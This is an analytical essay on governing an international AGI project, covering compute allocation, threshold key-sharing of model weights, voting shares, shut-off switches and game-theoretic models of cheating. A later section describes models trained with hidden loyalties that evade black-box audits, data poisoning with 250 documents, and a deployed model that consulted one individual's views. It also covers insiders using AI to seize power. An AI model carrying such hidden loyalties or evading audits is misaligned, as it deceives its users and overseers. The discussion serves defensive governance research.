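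EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) describes how applicants are chosen for computing time. Technical staff check that the job suits the machine, and outside experts review the science, judging each proposal on its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan. Successful applicants receive time in the order they applied. They get access within a month of the deadline and keep it for six months. The Governing Board decides on the largest allocations, and it approved the latest group of "extreme scale" projects in a decision published on 17 November 2026.

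Users of the AI factories get computing time for free. In return, they acknowledge the machines in their publications, help publicise the programme and submit a report when their allocation ends.

An international AI project could copy much of this, including the size categories, the fixed deadlines and the allocations that expire. The three selection criteria would need to change, because they are designed to identify good science and none concerns misuse. A peer reviewer who can judge whether a vaccine proposal is likely to work is still unlikely to discover that the applicant wants the results for something else. The users' reports have a similar weakness, because they suit a community that shares an interest in publishing. The project would want to compare them with logs that the users couldn't edit.

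Allocating computing time first come, first served would also cause problems if time were scarce and strategically valuable, because members with large research offices could submit proposals sooner and take most of it. Giving each member a fixed share, and using peer review to choose projects within that share, would be fairer to smaller members.

Europe applies stricter political tests to who owns its machines. MLex's *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants* reported that the European Commission would allow foreign participation in EU-funded AI facilities if European investors held the majority and the projects excluded high-risk suppliers. Users of the planned AI gigafactories, which will be much larger than the AI factories, will face "specific access conditions", according to a proposal published by the Council of the EU. Those conditions may become a better model for the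 project than today's calls, since the gigafactories will be closer in size to the machines that train leading models.

### Would armed forces be allowed in?

Brundage defines his project as civilian but says military use is one of the parts he is least sure about. One option he considers is for members to keep the project civilian and negotiate separate arms control agreements for less advanced military AI, such as autonomous weapons. The other is to allow defensive military work and perhaps share the results widely, so that no country gains an offensive advantage.

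Defence and attack are hard to separate in software. A model that finds security flaws for a member to repair can also find flaws in an opponent's systems, and the computation checked by the guarantee processor would be almost the same in both cases. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs might one day verify that a military drone's AI had learned to refuse offensive missions, but they call this one of their most speculative ideas. They also ask whether a strike on missiles in an opponent's territory would count as defensive.

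A civilian-only rule is easier to enforce because it can restrict who uses the computing power instead of what they compute. The project could deny chip time, model queries and model weights to defence ministries and their contractors. But a civilian laboratory could still pass its results to them, and the members' armed forces could buy products that the project's AI had helped to invent. The rule would also need an exception for any security agencies that guard the site or test its defences, with strict limits on what they could use.

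Rules that limit a project to civilian use can change when governments feel threatened. The EU funds a great deal of civilian research, but a 2025 EU regulation describes using EU funding programmes for defence and dual-use technology as a step towards being ready to defend Europe by 2030. Members of an AI project could face the same pressure halfway through. To make the civilian rule last, they could make it as hard to change as the rules in the chips, so that the host state could not open the project to its own armed forces during a crisis.

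### What would non-members get?

Countries outside the project would share its risks, and some might try to steal from it or race against it if they received nothing. Forethought proposes that the project offer benefits to any non-member "in good standing", meaning one that had not attacked members and could show it had not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. These countries could buy cheap, restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty.

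Countries in good standing would also get a share of the profits. Forethought would set aside 10% of the project's equity for them and divide half of it equally and half by population. If the project made $100 billion in profit and 180 countries qualified, each would receive about $28 million from the equal half, and a country with 1% of their combined population would get another $50 million. Countries that lost their good standing would receive nothing and could not trade in anything related to AI.

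This gives members a powerful means of punishment, which they could misuse against a country they disliked for other reasons. Forethought tries to limit the danger by treating decisions about good standing as major ones, which would need a two-thirds majority. But a country whose standing was in question would have no vote, so an independent panel might have to decide whether it had broken the rules.

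Brundage would vary access according to the risk. Outsiders could ask the most capable models a limited number of questions and use weaker ones more freely. Small, secure datacentres abroad would suit jobs that need very fast answers. Releasing models openly would give users the most freedom but could not be reversed.

Limits on the number of questions do little unless the project can tell its users apart. A rival training an imitation of the model could spread its questions over thousands of accounts, each within the limit. The project would have to identify its customers and look for accounts asking related questions, and this monitoring would reveal a lot about other countries' research and business. Running the model on flexHEG chips in the user's own country would protect that privacy but would make imitation harder to detect.

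### Dividing up the research secrets

Access to research secrets is the hardest of the four kinds to control, because hardware can do little to protect them. RAND notes that secrets can leak even through a screen visible to someone else, and a bandwidth cap that delays the theft of a model by a year would not noticeably delay the theft of a few pages of notes.

Under Brundage's plan to segment this knowledge, different people might know the methods for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for running models efficiently. Suppose the project has discovered three independent methods, each of which cuts the required computing to a third. Someone who knew all three could help a rival get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computing, while someone who knew only one could help the rival cut it only to a third.

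He also expects segmentation to help the project stay ahead, because the project would take in ideas from scientists around the world but share only some of its discoveries. That might reassure members who fear a rogue competitor, but it's an awkward policy for a project that borrows CERN's name and hopes to win the trust of scientists everywhere. Researchers may refuse to contribute ideas if they get few in return.

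The divisions would also make the work harder. A change in pretraining can cause a problem that appears only in reinforcement learning, and a team that sees just one stage may not be able to explain it. This would especially hinder safety researchers, who need to understand how the whole model came to behave as it does.

Segmentation also weakens a protection that Brundage considers essential. He wants staff to know enough to quickly disprove any false claim by the project's leaders. If each person knows less, fewer people can do that. The project could let a small group from several blocs see everything, so that somebody could always check the leaders' claims, but each member would be an especially valuable target for spies.

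If Brundage's proposed pilot showed that outsiders could not trust a segmented project, he might rely on the project's lead in computing power instead.

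## What would stop a member state or the project's own leaders from taking over?

Rules about access and quotas restrain scientists and junior staff. They do much less to restrain a government with a datacentre on its own soil, or a director who can change the rules. Forethought plans for one such case, in which the United States takes full control of the datacentres after the project has created AGI. Its proposal of January 2026 contains three physical safeguards:

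- Half of the compute is outside the United States, on the territory of other founding members.
- The leaders of every founding member have access to switches that shut the datacentres down.
- The founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them must agree before anyone can unlock the model. Forethought adds "if technically feasible" to this one.

### Splitting a key among nine founders

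Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the weights. This form of threshold secret sharing splits a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer than *k* learn nothing.

Suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to recover the secret number 7. They take a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 5*x*, and each country receives one point on it.

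| Country | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 22 |

If A and C compare points, they find that *y* rises by 10 while *x* rises by 2, so the slope is 5. One step back from A's point, the line crosses the axis at 12 − 5 = 7. A cannot work this out alone, because countless lines pass through its point and they cross the axis in different places. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share doesn't rule out any possible secret.

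Each of the nine founders would hold one point on a curve whose formula goes up to *x*⁵. It takes six points to determine such a curve, just as it takes two to determine a straight line, so any six founders could unlock the weights together. Any four could block the other five by refusing.

Five of the founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and together they are one share short of unlocking the model. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the chip industry and together have exactly enough shares to block an unlocking. The United States has one share like everyone else. It would need three allies to block an unlocking, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six could unlock the model without it. An American government that was paying for more than half of the project might not accept that.

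The founders would do better to split the 32-byte encryption key than the model weights. A Shamir share is as long as the secret, so splitting a two-terabyte model would give every founder a two-terabyte file to guard. Anyone who generated the key and handed out the shares could keep a copy. An existing cryptographic method avoids this by having each founder contribute its own random numbers, so that nobody sees the whole key while the founders make the shares.

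### After the founders unlock the weights

A split key protects the model's weights only while they are in storage. The chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so once six founders have released the key, the building contains a working copy. If the host state then sent in soldiers, they could keep the electricity on and give the model new instructions without breaking any encryption or carrying anything out. The weights are even more exposed during training, because they must stay readable to the chips for months.

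The chips could delete the key at regular intervals, so that the founders would have to supply it again each time. This would limit how long a usurper could use the model, if the chips' protections held up against a state with its own laboratories and unlimited time.

The split key is more useful for preventing a monopoly. If the United States seized a running model, the other founders would still have eight shares. They could use six of those to unlock a stored copy, then run it on the half of the compute outside America. This would work only if the project had already stored encrypted copies abroad.

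The half of the compute outside the United States would also be a weaker counterweight if it were split between countries. If the eight smaller founders divided it equally, each would have 6.25% of the total, an eighth of the American share. Separate sites could each run a finished model, but the draft SL5 standard's limits on outgoing data would make it hard for them to train a new one together. Forethought's draft treaty would also allow the whole foreign half to be located in a single country. This would counterbalance the American half much better, but it would create a second country capable of a takeover.

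Rulers who fear a coup often divide their armed forces so that no one commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control of computing helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. The table applies this test to an American seizure.

| How the other founders might respond | Who could defeat the response |
|---|---|
| Let the seized chips' operating licences expire | The chipmaker, by signing firmware that ignores the licences |
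| Unlock a stored copy and run it abroad | The chipmaker, if foreign chips need its regular approval to keep working |
| Call on staff to stop work at the seized site | The host state, by bringing in its own staff or AI agents |
| Withhold new chips and spare parts | The host state, if it has built up a stockpile |

If an American company made the chips and the US government could give it orders, that government alone might be able to defeat all four responses. The founders should therefore split control of the firmware signing key as carefully as control of the weights.

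### Counting the votes

Votes in Forethought's project follow ownership.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Non-member countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone and block any that it opposes. Major decisions need two-thirds. The United States and all the other founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. If the other eight founders had equal stakes of just under 1.9%, losing one of them would reduce the total to about 65%, and the United States would need votes from elsewhere.

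Forethought's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this condition. Under the draft treaty, the United States could therefore combine its votes with 15 points from later buyers and pass a major decision against all eight other founders. Adding the condition would let any four founders block such a decision, just as any four could refuse to unlock the weights.

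Shares owned by companies carry no votes, and the draft treaty does not specify whether they still count towards the total when votes are tallied. If companies bought the whole 23% offered for sale and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could carry major decisions alone. The same could happen at the start, before those shares were bought, because Forethought proposes selling them in stages. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which suggests a fixed total, but a real treaty would have to specify this.

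The list of major decisions matters as much as the voting arithmetic. It includes choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's aims, deploying models, releasing weights and amending the treaty. It does not include appointing or dismissing the project's leaders, choosing sites, or deciding who may use a model before deployment. If those count as ordinary decisions, the United States could make all of them alone.

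Forethought borrowed much of this from Intelsat, where the United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Forethought explains that 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 points, which the Americans could not get without some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. An AI project could use a similar rule to break deadlocks, though probably not for irreversible decisions such as releasing weights.

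Intelsat's first agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes a treaty that would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It argues that people will design better institutions after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But control of AGI might give the United States the power to ignore its partners when they renegotiate, which satellites did not. The founders would be safer if they agreed in advance on what terms apply should those talks fail.

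### Who could use the shut-off switches?

Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. Suppose one could, and each founder had a 2% chance per year of doing so wrongly because of a mistake, a hacked account or a leader's panic. The chance of at least one wrongful use in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If the switch needed two founders, the chance that two of them would act wrongly in the same year would be about 1.3%, and they would trigger the switch only if they did so at the same moment. To prevent a two-founder switch from being used, the United States would still have to win over seven of the other eight founders.

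The harm from a false alarm depends on what the switch does. Pausing a $10 billion datacentre with a useful life of four years wastes about $7 million a day, and staff can resume an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint. A switch that destroyed the chips could waste most of the $10 billion. Either switch would also cut off everyone who relied on the project's models. If hospitals and power companies came to rely on them, the founders might become too afraid of the consequences to use the switch.

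A host state could easily block a "stop" signal by cutting the cable. It would be harder to take over chips that stop unless they keep receiving signed permission to run, as with the operating licences in the flexHEG design. The host cannot forge the signatures, so it would have to break into the chips and get past their response to tampering.

A host that seized the chips could still use them until the current licence ran out. With three-month licences, it would have about 90 days if it acted the day after a renewal. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than the 10²⁷ at which members would need permission for a training run under Forethought's proposal. Weekly licences would cut this to about 1.2 × 10²⁶, but they would also give the founders far less time to fix a broken connection or replace a lost signing device before the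 chips stopped working.

A founder might also be tempted to misuse a switch, for example by threatening to shut the project down whenever it wanted a concession. Brundage worries that a company or country with a secret AI project might use its votes to slow the shared one and buy time to catch up. A switch would slow the shared project even more effectively than a vote. As with updates to the chips' rules, the danger is greatest if one country has secretly freed its own chips from the controls. But if six signatures were enough to renew a licence, the other eight founders could keep their own sites running.

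Forethought concedes that the United States might reject shared switches. As a milder alternative, it suggests that each founder could own a fraction of the project's GPUs and be able to destroy them if others broke the agreement. But if each founder's share of the GPUs matched its equity, the eight smaller founders together could destroy only 15% of the chips, which would hardly deter a country about to take the rest. To deter it, they would need to own a much larger share than they had paid for.

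### A balance of power, or only a promise of sovereignty?

Split keys and shut-off switches are meant to stop any member from using AI to dominate the others. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that flexHEGs might support. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no major state gets far ahead in AI. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state may get ahead but promises that its AI will not threaten the others' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

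States could maintain a balance of power through several kinds of limits. They could limit the compute or data used for each model, which is fairly easy to check. But research methods would keep improving, and a state with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them faster. Limiting each state's total compute would reduce that advantage and would require only good tracking of chip sales. Limiting what the models can do would address the danger most directly, but it would work only if developers could not cheat on the tests.

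Alternatively, each bloc could have a veto. The simplest version would let a bloc stop the others' chips. A more precise version would let it block only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments, but would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such a veto often. Its purpose would be to give lagging states some leverage when asking the leader to slow down or share its technology.

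The leading state gives up less under sovereignty guarantees, because it keeps most of the economic benefits of its lead. However, these guarantees are much harder to verify. States have restricted a known threat to nuclear deterrence before, in a treaty on missile defence. But AI might produce unforeseen threats, and inspectors looking for them might have to monitor a country's entire research system.

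A sovereignty guarantee also favours the leading state because a rival that accepts one lets the leader pull further ahead, and may be too weak to object by the time a dangerous new technology appears. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states that are behind to demand a balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage, and leading states to offer sovereignty instead. Forethought's plan gives the founders a balance of power through votes, keys and switches, and gives non-members in good standing a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. China would have only that promise if it stayed outside the project.

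None of these arrangements makes a takeover impossible, so they also have to make attempting one not worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two blocs to see when an agreement would hold. They assume that each bloc values winning an AI race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and that the first to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning. Under those conditions, a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement.

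The margin is thin. Give the existing balance a value of 1, winning 1.5 and losing 0. The expected value of breaking out, leaving aside any extra harm from a catastrophe, is:

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

So a bloc would stay in the agreement only if it thought a catastrophe would be worse than losing. If its chance of winning rose to 90%, the result would be about 1.2, and the bloc would have to fear catastrophe far more. If foreign sites and split keys lowered that chance to 50%, the result would be less than 0.7, and breaking out would make little sense. A country with half of the world's best-protected compute might initially have a chance of winning closer to 90% than to 50%, which is a good reason not to rely on votes alone.

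Aarne and Petrie also think that agreements based only on verification would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips, because the victim of cheating could respond immediately instead of first having to free its own chips from those rules.

### Loyalties hidden inside a model

The project's leaders might be able to take over without soldiers or a majority of votes, because they oversee the people who train the models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a model that advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without its users or auditors knowing. A director could have staff train such a loyalty into a model that every member state then used.

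The paper reports that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in ways that escape black-box audits, in which auditors see only the model's answers. It also describes a leading model in public use that consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase, from sophisticated loyalties that need no trigger. They consider simple backdoors feasible now. They think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, but might acquire them soon.

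Forethought's treaty would require rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. These rules would stop a director from openly writing such a loyalty into the AI's instructions, but a hidden loyalty would not appear in any document.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences: secure training systems, audits of the training data, audits of the finished model, and monitoring of what the model does in use. They call all four significantly underdeveloped. Data audits, for example, could miss the few documents needed to compromise a model. In an Anthropic experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. If a training set contained a billion documents and auditors read a million of them at random, their chance of seeing even one of the 250 would be 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%, and they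 would still have to recognise it as malicious.

Auditors can examine a finished model's internals as well as question it, but in most organisations they would need the leaders' permission. In an international project, the treaty could give each founding state's experts the right to examine the weights and training records on site, so they would not need to take a copy. If several teams worked separately, a director who wanted to hide a loyalty in the model would have to deceive or corrupt all of them, and each team would have good reason to look hard for loyalty to another country.

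### Secret use and false statements

A director could also misuse an honest model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased system and gradually begin using it to gain power. Coups have traditionally needed many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, but advanced AI could let a small group do much of the work alone.

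AI agents weaken whistleblowing, which Brundage relies on most to protect against false statements by leaders. Whistleblowers can report only what they know about, and if AI agents carry out a secret plan, there may be no employee who could notice it. The project would need to log the leaders' own use of the models and let auditors from several member states read the logs, because the director's account might otherwise be the only one.

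Staff who notice something wrong need someone to tell. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a channel that has to resolve safety complaints, not just record them. A representative would argue the case so that the person who complained could stay anonymous. Her report concerns a project run by the American government, and she would extend American whistleblower laws to protect its staff. An international project would need protection for employees of every nationality, including protection from their own governments.

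Urgent warnings would have a separate channel, modelled on the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, when the fullest public description appeared, any official could write a message but only the NSA could send it. In an international project, whoever had that power could hold back a warning about itself, so urgent messages should go to all the founders at once.

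Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes dividing the leaders' powers. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. The people who estimate the risk of catastrophe would be separate from those responsible for managing it, and an internal audit team would check both. She would also have the project prepare plans for emergencies such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

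Splitting duties like this means that a director would have to persuade or deceive more people to take over, but it does little if the director chooses all of them. Under Forethought's voting rules, the country with 52% of the vote might appoint the director, the auditors and the board, unless the treaty made those appointments major decisions. Outside auditors are also a weak check if the organisation controls what they see, as OpenAI did when it chose the dates that METR could examine. The treaty could let auditors choose which dates and records to examine, and stop the director from dismissing them.

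More broadly, Brundage proposes separating where AI capabilities are located from who makes decisions about them. CERN concentrates expensive machines in one place while many countries share control, and governments often let one electricity company serve a region but regulate how it behaves. His project would take advice from governments and the public on how the AI should behave and what risks are acceptable. More serious decisions would need approval from a wider range of people, much as American states have to ratify changes to the constitution.

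He would also leave some decisions to people chosen at random, because they would be less likely to have a stake in a rival project. They would be hard to bribe in advance, since nobody would know who would be chosen. But they would rely heavily on the project's experts for information, so they would need their own advisers and access to staff who disagreed with the leaders.

Brundage's examples have an important limit. Governments can enforce rules on an electricity company because they have courts and police and the company does not. But an organisation with far better AI than anyone else might eventually be stronger than the governments that supervise it.

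### Does one project concentrate too much power?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the most detailed case against merging AI projects. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Merging AI projects into one makes it easier for a small group to seize power permanently. It removes rivals, who have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's misconduct. Secret loyalties also become easier to hide when fewer independent experts can look for them. Without competition pushing it to sell its best models widely, a single project could keep them for itself and leave everyone else with much weaker ones. A government can also work more closely with one project than with several, which makes the two less able to check each other.

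Designers of a single project could try to restore some of the competition it removes. Forethought considers letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project could also publish more about its capabilities and accept limits such as bans on political lobbying or investing in the media.

Forethought doubted that these measures would be as reliable as real competition. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly that shares its models because of a policy can change the policy. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to being robust enough, and asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful.

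An international project is better placed to prevent a takeover than a purely American one. Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government* that if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It also expects each country in a coalition to insist on safeguards because it fears domination by the rest. This argument is convincing only if the other members can do more than vote. Eight governments with 15% of the shares could protest about a takeover in Washington, but to stop one they would need working switches, datacentres outside the United States and their own access to the model weights. These parts of the plan depend on unproven hardware and are the ones the United States is most likely to reject.

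Without a single project, a private company might build AGI first. Its chief executive might then outmanoeuvre or ignore the board, and even a well-run company would answer to shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought expects that the government would step in anyway and hastily set up a national project without foreign partners. In its January 2026 proposal, Forethought tentatively preferred an international project to the other feasible options. According to a footnote, the author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems safe.

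The objection applies much less to Brundage's first step, in which companies share only a building and remain rivals, than to his third, in which they lose most of their independence by pooling their methods and training one system together. But the shared hardware could already create a single point of control at the first step, because whoever can withhold licences from the chips can stop every company in the building. The founders would therefore need to settle who holds the licence keys before anyone switches on the first chips, even if the companies never merge their research.

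## Would companies and countries take part, and how could they begin?

Split keys, foreign datacentres and outside auditors can protect a project only once it has members. No treaty can force a major state to join, and a government that forced its companies to join might get little cooperation from them. Each country and company would therefore have to expect to gain more by taking part than by staying out.

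### What each party would gain, and what might put it off

Brundage argues that chipmakers could win sales that export controls would otherwise block. Energy suppliers and construction firms would profit too. But as long as customers compete for every chip, security features add cost and delay without adding sales, and some buyers would avoid a chip that foreign governments can switch off. Governments would probably have to require the features or pay for them.

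An AI company might join to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence, which Brundage expects governments might do if AI advances faster than its safety and security. Members would also benefit from public spending on security, and their leaders would gain prestige. The leading company has the strongest reason to refuse, because pooling would give its advantage to competitors. Brundage concedes that some versions of the project could make AI companies' share prices collapse. Companies would lose much less in the first step, in which they keep their models.

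By taking part, the United States could gain better access to allied talent and resources, more influence over how AI develops, and greater legitimacy abroad, according to Forethought's study of Intelsat. America's main reason to refuse is that its companies already lead. It might also object that, if the safeguards worked, smaller countries could stop a project that America was mostly paying for.

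The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply things the project could not easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the $100 million machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips. These countries could trade their cooperation for access to the best models and a say in how the project uses them. But they might lose bargaining power once the project had its chips, because it would depend less on new deliveries and they would still need its models for years. They would therefore want their rights written into the treaty before they contributed much.

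China would gain some assurance about American military AI and a lower risk of a catastrophe that harmed both countries. In return, it would have to open its datacentres to inspection and trust hardware that its main rival had helped to design. It might also do better by waiting. Brundage thinks China's chip industry could compete more directly with the West's in several years, which would let it negotiate from a stronger position.

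Countries with little compute mostly want access to advanced AI, and a small payment can buy some. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland. The Czech Republic is contributing €7.37 million, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026). That is about 1.9% of the price, and it gives Czech researchers and companies access. A similar stake in an AI project would bring very little control, though, and might bind a country to rules the large members wrote. Brundage suggests that hesitant countries could start as observers.

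### Small matched steps and conditional promises

Even parties that would all benefit may hesitate, because whoever moves first takes a risk. Brundage suggests two ways to reduce that risk.

One way to begin is for companies to contribute compute in small, matched steps. Company A could commit 1% of its compute, company B could do the same, A could then go to 3%, and so on. If each company has 100,000 chips and triples its total contribution every round, each would have committed 1,000 chips after the first round, 3,000 after the second and 9,000 after the third.

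| Round | Total from each company | Chips A has committed that B has not yet matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 9% | 6,000 |
| 4 | 27% | 18,000 |

Brundage wants to avoid any single moment when someone takes a major risk, but by the fourth round A is risking 18,000 chips on B's good faith. If the companies added two percentage points each round instead, A would never be more than 2,000 chips ahead. At one round every three months, reaching 27% would then take 14 rounds, or three and a half years, instead of four rounds, or one year.

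Matching works best for things a company can take back. If B breaks its promise, A can withdraw its chips and lose only some computing time, but it can't take back a training method that B's engineers have already learned. Companies could therefore match chips, money and staff early on, and wait to share research secrets until they had more reason to trust one another. They would also need to verify each contribution, and could eventually use the counters in guarantee processors to do so.

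Brundage also suggests an assurance contract, in which nobody owes anything until enough parties have signed. Suppose six AI companies want Nvidia to add a security feature that costs $1.2 billion to develop and is worth $400 million to each of them. A company that paid for it alone would lose $800 million. Under a contract that takes effect only once four companies sign, each of the four would pay $300 million, for a net gain of $100 million.

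If Nvidia put the feature in every chip, the fifth and sixth companies could still refuse to sign and get it for free. Requiring all six signatures would prevent this, but it would let any one company hold out for better terms. As a compromise, signatories could receive the improved chips first.

The two methods work well together. A contract could start the first round once enough companies and governments had signed it, and matched steps could follow.

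### When would an agreement hold?

Members can cheat or leave after joining. Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc model shows when a bloc would gain from cheating. It assumes that both blocs race once one detects cheating.

With the agreement again worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe worth 0, a bloc has no reason to cheat as long as:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

The table shows how confident of victory a bloc would have to be before cheating paid off.

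| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Cheating pays above this chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie prefer the second row. They think valuing winning at 1.5 is a compromise between states that want as much territory and wealth as possible, which might value it at 2 to 10, and states that mainly want to keep what they have. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because a race without any agreement should be more dangerous. But the model depends on what governments believe, and a president who thought the risk was 1% would be more willing to cheat than the researchers' answers suggest.

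Aarne and Petrie's second condition is also wrong. They write that cheating is never worthwhile, however likely victory is, if the chance of catastrophe is greater than 1 divided by the value of winning. Their own formula gives a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. The agreement is therefore safe above a 33% risk, not 67%, if winning is worth 1.5, and above a 67% risk, not 33%, if winning is worth 3. In the second case the published threshold is too low, so some fragile agreements would look secure.

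The model has other limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, although most governments would prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the tipping point in the second row would fall from 74% to about 68%. The model also leaves out the possibility that a bloc with a huge lead could slow down to make its own AI safer, which would make cheating more attractive. It has only two players, who either comply or cheat, whereas real members would have to decide how to respond to a refused inspection or a suspicious building.

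The same formula applies to the decision to join. A bloc with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. To prefer the agreement, it would have to believe that the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or get better terms. The weaker bloc, with a 20% chance of winning, would get only 0.27 from racing, so it could make large concessions and still do better by joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest this kind of bargain, which helps to explain why Forethought's design gives the United States just over half of the votes.

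If cheating is detected quickly, the cheater's chance of winning the race stays close to 50%, so good verification hardware makes an agreement easier to keep. That hardware does not exist yet, and states would have to decide whether to join before it does. Asking them to develop the hardware together first, while they remain free to race, would be easier than asking them to accept limits they cannot yet verify.

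### Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

Intelsat is the best precedent for an American-led project that allies joined willingly. In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Comsat, the company Congress created for the task, raised $200 million from eager investors and ordered the first satellite before other countries had signed an agreement.

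According to Forethought, allies put little pressure on the United States to share. The American government wanted a quick victory in the space race, goodwill in developing countries and an alternative to a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It also needed other countries' consent for ground stations on their territory. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated the best terms they could. Members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical data. They also received contracts in proportion to their investment if their prices and quality were competitive.

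Intelsat started quickly because its founders postponed the hardest questions. International talks began after August 1962, the founders signed interim agreements in 1964, and the first satellite flew in 1965. The permanent agreements, which reduced American control, took four years, from February 1969 to February 1973. An AI project could likewise begin with a short interim agreement covering only secure hardware, and negotiate over shared models later.

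But Intelsat never had to include its main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small. Armed forces also set up separate satellite systems, so Intelsat's members did not have to share their most sensitive capabilities. Forethought acknowledges that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses. It adds that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, and so has a stronger reason to share.

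The Baruch Plan needed Soviet consent, and it failed. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. It offered to give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

Brundage accepts that his project might fail as the Baruch Plan did, but he points out three differences. The Baruch Plan covered all nuclear fission, while his project covers only the most capable AI. Private companies developed AI, whereas a military programme developed the bomb, so the people involved have different interests and habits. The chip supply chain is also unusually concentrated, while North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. This last difference is the most useful for enforcing an agreement, but it will shrink if China builds its own supply chain.

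These differences don't settle who should give up an advantage first, the question that divided the Americans and the Soviets. Matched steps partly solve this problem, because neither side has to give up much before the other acts. But they are harder to apply to a single key that controls every chip. If an American company kept the firmware signing key while China opened its datacentres to inspectors, the offer to China would be much like the one the Soviet Union rejected.

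### What governments have pooled so far

European governments have begun to pool money and computing power for AI, but not to design secure hardware together. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Its stated purpose does not include developing secure chips or buildings. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it will be a non-profit organisation with €800 million in private pledges over five years.

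The EU's planned gigafactories are much larger. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called them "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Interest, *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost at about €10 billion in public and €20 billion in private money, most of it not yet guaranteed.

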